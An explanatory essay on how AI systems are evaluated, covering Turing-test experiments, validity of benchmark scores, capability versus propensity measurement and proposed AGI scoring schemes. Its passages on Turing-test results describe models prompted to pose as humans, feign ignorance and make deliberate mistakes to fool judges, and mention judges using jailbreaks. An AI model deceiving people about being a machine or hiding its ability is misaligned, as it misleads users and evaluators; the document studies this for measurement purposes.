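# Testing AI for specific capabilities and safety properties instead of general intelligence

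## What AI evaluations test and why the target is disputed

An AI evaluation measures an AI system's behaviour to inform decisions about the system. Examples include exams for chatbots, attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, and trials of driverless cars on public roads. Researchers disagree about what such tests should target. Some want to know whether a machine can pass for a person. Others ask whether it amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. A third group would instead test for particular abilities and safe behaviour.

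The mood at a Royal Society meeting in London on 2 October 2025 was to set aside tests of general intelligence. The meeting marked the 75th anniversary of Alan Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the source of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. The programme in the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) included a panel on what AGI is and what "the Turing Test for the future" should be. More than 175 people attended in person and more than 1,000 online, according to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025).

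*Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reported broad agreement among the speakers that people are too easily duped for a pass to mean much. Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who hosted the day, said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings", and Sarah Dillon of Cambridge said a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of the intellectual operations of a human. The final panel generally thought AGI was too vague to be a useful goal, according to *75 Years of the Turing Test*, an account that one attendee published the next day. Shannon Vallor of Edinburgh University suggested asking "what exactly does the machine do?" instead of whether it is intelligent. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked whether the field now needed tests of robustness, truth and reasoning. Safety came up all day and was the main concern of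 Alan Kay, the computing pioneer who gave the opening keynote. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a driverless car that hit a jet on an airport apron, a kind of obstacle missing from its training data.

The meeting produced a general direction more than a design. The position paper that followed, *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test* (Hawes, 2026), drew on the talks to explore how people might talk differently about machine intelligence and ask more of it. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, described a "fairly unanimous judgment" against the test. But most of the speakers came from universities, and in the attendee's account William Isaac of Google DeepMind looked rather isolated as the only company representative on the AGI panel, so the agreement is weak evidence of what the people who build AI systems think. A second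 meeting that month, in Cambridge, reached a milder verdict. According to the King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight*, participants held that Turing's test is not dead but has become "a limiting metaphor", and they wanted evaluations of how a model learns under constraints, what processes underlie its behaviour and what social value it has.

### What goes into a score

Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam. A system, a harness, a set of tasks and a scoring rule produced that number, and someone then draws a claim from it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks this process down further, which shows how much the score alone leaves out.

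Evaluators need to identify the system by name and version, and say whether it is the original model or a variant with further training. A hospital that buys next year's version, or one retrained on its own records, is buying a system that the evaluators did not test.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and instructions. A score can depend heavily on details such as whether the model can search the web, how many words of working it can write before answering, and whether the prompt includes worked examples. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) in which the model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard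 harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that ran the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Both figures are correct, but they measure different combinations of model and software.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) turns this into a rule for reading scores. An auditor lists the decisions that success depends on, such as whether to retry a failed step and when to submit an answer, and records whether the model or the harness makes each one. If the harness makes decisions credited to the model, the score supports claims only about the model and harness together. On τ-bench, a test of AI agents that deal with simulated customers, the audit found that reward varied by 0.267 across the harnesses supplied with the benchmark.

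The usual exam questions are closed-ended (the system picks one of the options), take a single turn, and supply every relevant fact. Carro and colleagues distinguish these from open-ended tasks, where the system has to produce something new, and from tasks with many steps or several rounds of conversation, which are closer to what happens when a doctor sees a patient.

Scoring is simple when a test has an answer key, but open-ended answers need a grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that automated evaluations often use another language model as the grader, because this makes large numbers of tests practical and keeps the marking consistent. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, since models tend to prefer their own output. They also warn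 against confusing a metric with the quality it stands in for. Accuracy, for example, is the share of right answers and gives every question the same weight, so misnaming a nerve lowers the score as much as recommending a lethal dose.

Evaluators can use a single score to support different claims. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) says they should begin by stating what a higher score should mean. It could mean a better average over the test's questions or mastery of more of the separate skills those questions require, and the two are not directly comparable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and it took comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2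 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide's three stages. Defining the objective is part of the first stage, which comes before running the test and reporting the result.

### Four claims from one exam

People who hear about the 90% exam score tend to conclude that the AI knows medicine, that it is generally intelligent, that it is safe for patients, or that it will help patients. The exam provides different evidence for each of these claims.

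Whether the score shows that the model "knows medicine" depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality it is named for. The score could come from medical understanding, but also from having seen the questions in training or from skill at ruling out wrong options. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, object that developers build medical benchmarks from licensing-exam questions without checking their construct validity, and their own comparison with real clinical data found significant gaps. A single score can also hide what kind of knowledge a model has. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tested 71 models on questions matched to the content of the US medical licensing exam and gave each a profile across 11 topics instead of one total. Two models that both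 score 90% may be weak in different topics, which matters when choosing one for a children's ward.

A medical exam is much weaker evidence that a model is generally intelligent than that it is competent in medicine, because of the exam's limited coverage. Coverage is the share of the capabilities, failures and situations that matter which a set of tests reaches. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses a term from psychology, content validity, for much the same thing, which is whether an evaluation takes in the full scope of its target or "only an easily measurable subset". *Eval Factsheets* (2025) points out that a rigorous test of mathematical problem-solving supports no conclusion about creative writing. Extending a claim from medicine to general intelligence requires either many more tests or some reason to believe that one underlying ability drives performance on all of them. Coverage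 matters for narrower claims too, since every item in a set of safety tests may be sound while the set misses a failure that causes harm.

"It is safe for patients" describes a different kind of property. A capability is what a system can do when it is set up well and tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It finds the best allocation when those factors are absent, but consistently assigns work unfairly when they are present. Safety properties are the features of a system's behaviour that bear on harm, such as refusing dangerous requests or staying within its permissions. They often depend on propensities.

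Capabilities and propensities also call for different mathematics. In item response theory, the standard statistical model of exams, the chance of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

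P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is highest over a band of good values in the middle. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of 500 dollars, and an over-cautious one takes the certain 10. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability, so a capability is the special case in which a system can't have too much.

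The researchers tested this on six families of language models, whose tendencies they deliberately pushed in both directions. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that lack of ability would not affect the results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the distinction between propensities and capabilities than for forecasts of how a model would behave in a hospital. However, one of the four tendencies they studied, making claims about things one does not know, is clearly relevant to medicine. A doctor who is unsure can refer the patient to someone else. An exam that counts only right answers gives no credit for doing so, and a model could score 90% while guessing confidently on the other 10%.

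The last claim, "it will help patients", depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. An exam might measure medical knowledge perfectly and still poorly predict how much a model helps in a clinic, where patients may leave out the important symptom or a tired doctor may ignore the screen. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) cites Alaa and colleagues' finding that models' benchmark scores correlate poorly with their performance in real clinical scenarios. It calls this a crisis of construct validity, which shows that the terms are used loosely, although psychologists often count successful prediction as part of the evidence that a test measures the right thing. The two problems still need different remedies, because better questions may fix a test that measures the wrong quality, but finding out whether patients benefit requires a study with patients.

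### The rival aims

People who favour imitation tests want to know whether a machine can pass for a human. To test the medical model this way, patients would have a conversation and guess whether they were talking to a doctor. Language models already do well on such tests. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona.

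Those who want to score general ability would add exams in law, physics, planning and many other subjects, and look at the breadth of the results. This aim is the one most closely tied to AGI and to disputes about whether it has arrived. In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said it had. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg disagreed.

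A targeted evaluation tests one stated capability or safety property, such as whether a model can read an X-ray or whether it will give instructions for making a poison.

Finally, some people would judge a system by its effects on patients and staff once it is in use. The University of Cambridge's *Beyond the Turing test* summarises a *Science* article arguing that part of the assessment should cover whether an AI intervention benefits society overall, including its longer-term effects on people other than the user.

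Research effort is spread unevenly over these aims. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers by their goals and methods. They put 72 under benchmarking, which serves both general and specific aims, and 13 under a safety-centred tradition that looks for the worst a system might do. Only four measured real-world impact, partly, they suggested, because experiments with human participants are slow and expensive, but they expected this work to grow. The counts are a rough guide because they chose the papers for variety.

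### Who uses the results

Developers use evaluations to track progress, to show that a new method beats an old one and to decide whether a model is fit to release. Buyers have a narrower interest. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a model can draft discharge letters, and its ranking against other models matters only if it helps answer that question. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators use the term "capability evaluations" when asking whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations use the same term when asking whether it can automate a task. A report written for one group could easily mislead the other.

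The public mostly sees the headline score, without the test harness or the list of topics. A patient deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice mainly needs to know whether the chatbot is safe, but the tools for checking safety are still poor. Osborne and Barez (2026) call the need for better tools urgent in *Flying blind into the AI age*.

Governments have begun to write evaluations into law. Burden and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act uses the word in two senses. In the first, an evaluation establishes whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. One of those duties is evaluation in the second sense, which means testing the model again to find and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice also suggests taking propensities into account, according to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which provides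 test items for measuring them.

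## The case for human-imitation tests and its limits

Turing made the original case for human-imitation tests in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions followed ordinary usage, a Gallup poll could settle the question. Turing thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

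In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Because the answers are typed, looks and voices don't affect the result, and the game tests only intellectual abilities. Passing would be evidence that a machine thinks, but Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, so failing would not be evidence that it doesn't think.

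Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. This was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, although people often treat it as the pass mark. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) notes that Turing kept varying the test's conditions instead of specifying a controlled experiment, so the test has no official version. Most researchers now have a machine and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human.

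The best argument for the test is that the judge may ask anything, so developers can't train a model on the questions in advance. Turing compared the test to a viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet why a line compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day, then challenges each answer. A machine that had only stored the poem would soon be stuck. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, apply the same reasoning to current benchmarks, most of which are narrow and fixed, so a high score may reflect memorised answers.

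A test can keep this freedom without requiring the computer to deceive anyone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed one, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional, with internet access and ordinary software. The work might begin with training as a call centre operator and continue with real calls and feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the human. Ng objects to published test sets because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He also argues that fooling judges doesn't measure useful work, which he sees as the aim of AI development.

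An employer would learn far more from Ng's version than from a chat. But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system would have to do, and success in a call centre is weak evidence that it could do accountancy. Both tests also let judges choose the tasks. If each judge chooses different ones, it is hard to tell whether this year's system is better than last year's or just had an easier judge.

### Machines that pass

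Jones and Bergen ran the most thorough experiment so far, first published as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version of May 2026 added a longer replication. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The typical conversation was only eight messages long.

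The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. A short prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, and gave some background such as recent news. A longer prompt also told them to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine over the real person.

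| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes if judges can't pick out the human more often than chance. This standard is weak by itself, because judges who guessed at random would pass any machine. ELIZA's low score shows that these judges were not guessing. Judges in both groups also chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

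In the replication, 205 people from Prolific played fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over real people was smaller than GPT-4.5's had been. Because the model and the game length both changed, the experiment can't show which was responsible.

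Without the persona, neither model passed among the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a developer could train the persona into the model. This is a good defence of the claim that the model and prompt pass together, but it leaves open how much credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. They had first tried five prompts on seven models. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

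In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and asked it to write its own prompt. It wrote instructions to play a Finnish student or worker who types quickly on a phone, hesitates and sometimes forgets details. The games were in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to expose the model because training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games with no time limit, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

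The result is less secure than the American one. Segersven and Henttonen counted it as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a rule that makes small experiments easier to pass. With 36 games, the model would have failed only if judges had been right in about two-thirds of them. They also told the model the length of each human answer so it could match it.

### What a pass rewards

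The Royal Society speakers' complaint that people are too easily duped is old, and ELIZA has been the standard example for decades. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), explains that the program looks for key words and turns them into questions, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" brings the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are. Judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

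ELIZA's scores are still a problem for the test. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, yet without a persona it scored about the same in Jones and Bergen's experiment. An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), had found that ELIZA scored higher than GPT-3.5 and than GPT-4 with some prompts. A test of intelligence ought to separate such systems easily. Jones and Bergen found that many people who chose ELIZA had reasons, such as that an AI would not be so rude. This partly answers the charge that the judges were gullible, but it also means that scores depend on what the public expects of AI in a given year, and those expectations may be wrong. In the Finnish experiment, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of the human in 23 exchanges and were right in two of them.

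Low expectations can also help a machine pass. In 2014, at an event marking the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They had used Turing's 70% prediction as the pass mark. The chatbot's developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led judges to forgive its poor answers, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). Temtsin and colleagues see the same trick in later prompts that told GPT-4 models to be young, sassy and bad at maths.

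Jones and Bergen argue that tricks can't fully explain a pass in the three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half of the real people it faces. However, they acknowledge that those people, who were not playing a character, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

The test also penalises a machine for being better than a person. Turing foresaw that perfect arithmetic would give a computer away and proposed that it make deliberate mistakes. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Seventy-five years later, judges who took a witness's ignorance as a sign that it was human were among the most accurate, so a model has to feign ignorance to pass. The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for itself in Finland included warnings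 against lists, balanced arguments and understanding too quickly. A hospital would want its medical model to do the opposite, so the version most easily mistaken for a human doctor might be less useful to consult.

Block's main objection would stand even if every judge were perfect. Suppose people wrote down every sensible conversation of a certain length and stored them all in a machine. After each remark from the judge, the machine would find a stored conversation that began in the same way and type out its next line. It would pass the test without any thought of its own. Block concluded that no pattern of behaviour is enough by itself for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing needn't resemble ours, and Block would call a Martian with a very different mind intelligent.

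*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. In *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) denies that such a machine could pass. The obvious difficulty is the machine's size. If a judge could choose between just 1,000 remarks at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block can answer that the argument concerns what intelligence is, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. But size matters to people who test real systems. Four turns, roughly what judges managed in the five-minute games, would allow 10¹² conversations, which a data centre could store. A fixed exam of a few thousand questions is far easier still to memorise, so Block's worry is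 a better reason to distrust written exams than long interviews.

### Harder versions

Most of the evidence comes from short chats between strangers with no special training. Defenders of the test can fairly argue that a longer version with better judges would be harder to pass.

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They set no time limit and also ran the original game, in which a man imitates a woman. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games but were right in only 16 of 37 when a man played. They took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, and the researchers suggest that five-minute limits may explain why other models passed. Their data give this little support, since the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model, and they prompted it to answer in formal language. LLaMa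 and GPT-5 later passed in fifteen-minute games, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed in games of 30 to 100 minutes, so the model and the prompt more likely explain why GPT-4-Turbo failed.

The choice of judge may matter more than the length of the test. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots often were no better at spotting them. Their approach made more difference. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings, and only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning. Accuracy was highest when judges typed nonsense or used jailbreaks, which are messages meant to override a model's instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may simply have been more skilled. Specialist knowledge can also help. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could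 not talk convincingly about fear.

Expert, adversarial judges would probably make the test less dependent on credulity, and long conversations rule out anything like Block's table. But the test would still reward a machine for hiding ability. Better judges may even increase that reward, because they would notice more of the things a machine does too well. Ng's test avoids this by letting the machine work as well as it can, so it no longer tests imitation.

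### Passing as a person

Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness, or of whether a system can stand in for a real person without anyone noticing. Passing as a person is a specific and dangerous capability. Bergen mentions people who would use bots to obtain social security numbers or win votes, and Jones advises being much less confident that a stranger online is human. Judges familiar with chatbots did no better than other judges, which suggests that general awareness of AI offers little protection. Temtsin and colleagues, who defend the test as a measure of intelligence, also note that there are no mature methods for measuring how well chatbots deceive, and think the imitation game could serve as a warning sign.

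Used this way, the test can be adapted to particular threats. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages, and asked the author's friends and colleagues to judge. When the system competed with the real author, judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, they chose the system in seven of ten. Both results are compatible with chance, so they don't establish whether the system can pass for the author. Speech was still harder for machines early in 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified about 84% of spoken dialogues between a human and a machine.

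For this purpose, the persona prompt is no longer a weakness of the experiment, because a fraudster would write one too and testers need to know what a model can do with the best instructions available. The results are much weaker evidence of propensity, because the researchers told the models to pose as human. Finding out whether a customer service bot would deny being a machine when a caller sincerely asks requires a separate test in which nobody has told the bot to lie.

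## The case for scoring general intelligence

For most of AI's history, a system did one job. A chess program could beat the world champion but do nothing else, whereas a single language model can now draft a contract, plan a holiday and debug software. People who want to score general ability think this breadth is current systems' most important feature, and that tests of single skills miss it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes breadth from level of ability, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in the same article that predicting the next word requires knowing grammar and a great deal about the world. A model that learns to do this can therefore attempt an open-ended range of requests.

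Targeted evaluation can't cover every use of a model in advance, because nobody has thought of most of them. A hospital might test a model on discharge letters, and nurses might then use it to translate leaflets and work out shift patterns. A general measure would help if it predicted how well a model handles untested tasks. The prediction works only if models that do better on some tasks also tend to do better on others, which researchers study with a statistical method called factor analysis.

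A common measure would also make progress easier to follow. Without one, each developer can publish whichever results make its own model look good. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) argues that shared definitions would let people compare models, assess risks and give regulators clear criteria. It also notes that some people use AGI to mark the point at which extreme risks begin, such as those from systems that deceive people or improve themselves.

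### The charge of vagueness

Measuring progress towards AGI requires an agreed end point, and critics say there isn't one. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported limited agreement on what the term means and no clear way to measure it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that a goal can look clear from a distance and become blurred when we reach it. A traveller can walk towards a mountain range, for example, without being able to name the step at which the mountains begin. On this view, disputes over borderline systems don't show that the goal was meaningless.

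Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, starts from a similar view but reaches the opposite conclusion. People disagree about whether AGI means matching humans or exceeding them, whether it covers all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether to judge it by economic value or efficient learning. These differences might not have mattered if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. Progress has been much less even, so the same system can now count as AGI under one definition but not another.

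Irving's reply is a good defence of AGI as a direction for research. It is less helpful for defending a test, which has to produce a result even for systems that are close to general intelligence. Anyone who wants to score general intelligence has to choose a definition and defend it.

Scoring general intelligence could still be a poor choice if general intelligence doesn't exist. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it doesn't, and that abilities can even conflict. Young children's minds are so changeable that they learn quickly but are bad at long-term planning. Her objection is stronger against a single score than against a scheme that reports several abilities separately.

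### Breadth, level and ten components

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately on performance and breadth. Performance had six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. Breadth was either narrow or general, so a chess engine could be superhuman and narrow. They rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning it was equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. They also treated autonomy separately, since a very capable system may still act only when someone asks it to.

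The scheme gave people a shared vocabulary but no test. Scientific American noted that the scheme did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human skill that defined each level.

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied a list of tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten components, each worth 10% of the total, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this classification of human abilities from more than a century of test results, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

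| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
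| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each component divides into smaller skills with their own weights. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning, and 1 for adaptation, which is working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 received half the points for induction and none for adaptation. Speed consists of ten skills worth 1 point each, and GPT-5 scored only on reading, writing and arithmetic.

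The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result, because most people find the tasks easy. They include recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day and keeping to a format agreed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up these gaps with workarounds they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can reread a huge document at every step, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They argue that these workarounds make a model look more general than it is, and that rereading takes too much computation when a task lasts weeks.

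The scheme lists tasks instead of fixed questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also means that two graders may give the same model different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously but doesn't state whether performing tasks when prompted is enough to meet it. The paper also notes that an established theory of human ability does not settle how to adapt the tests to machines or weight the results, so those choices had to be made for AI.

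### What an average hides

Equal weights and a simple total make the result easy to read, but very different systems can get the same score. If each of the ten components is marked out of 100, a system that scores 60 on all of them averages 60. So does a system that scores 90 on six components and 15 on the other four, which are long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed.

The uneven system would probably do much better at writing a grant application from supplied documents, but it would be close to useless at following a patient for a month, which requires reading scans and remembering earlier conversations. The average also measures progress poorly. If the developer raised the six strong scores from 90 to 100, the average would rise to 66 without fixing any of the weaknesses.

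Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes penalising unevenness with a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the ten scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

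| Summary | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 44 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 30 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 15 |

Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (Fourati's figure for the ordinary average) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The lower figures were close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks, which Fourati takes as support for the measure, though two models and two benchmarks are too few to establish much.

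The stricter averages also depend on how scores of zero are treated. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small number, which gives a geometric mean of 16. An even smaller number would give a lower mean. On the same figures, raising memory storage from 0 to 30 would add 3 points to the ordinary average but raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

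Which of the two systems is better depends on the work, so a harsher formula can't settle it. Searching the web is a good substitute for recall when someone wants a train time, but not when the missing fact is what a patient said yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

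DeepMind's later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the total and lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developer has never seen. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

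Scoring systems against a sample of people adds the human comparison missing from the 2023 scheme and makes each score easy to interpret. It also shows how demanding generality is. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample, but most people would fail that standard because few are above average at everything.

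The scheme is still a plan, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues published are hypothetical. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them. They also say that anyone deploying a system must still test it on the actual job. For example, a hospital needs to test a model on discharge letters to find out whether it fails at them, though a cognitive profile might explain why.

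### Measuring how fast a system learns

Both lists of abilities mostly record what a system can already do. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, argued in 2019 that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training. A program that has played millions of games of Go may be superhuman at Go but unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, AGI is a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

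The first ARC-AGI benchmark was designed to test general intelligence with coloured grids. The test-taker saw a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and had to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People took about 30 seconds on average. Language models did badly until late 2024, when developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

The puzzles then became more familiar to the models. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models no longer needed to adapt. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers and referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

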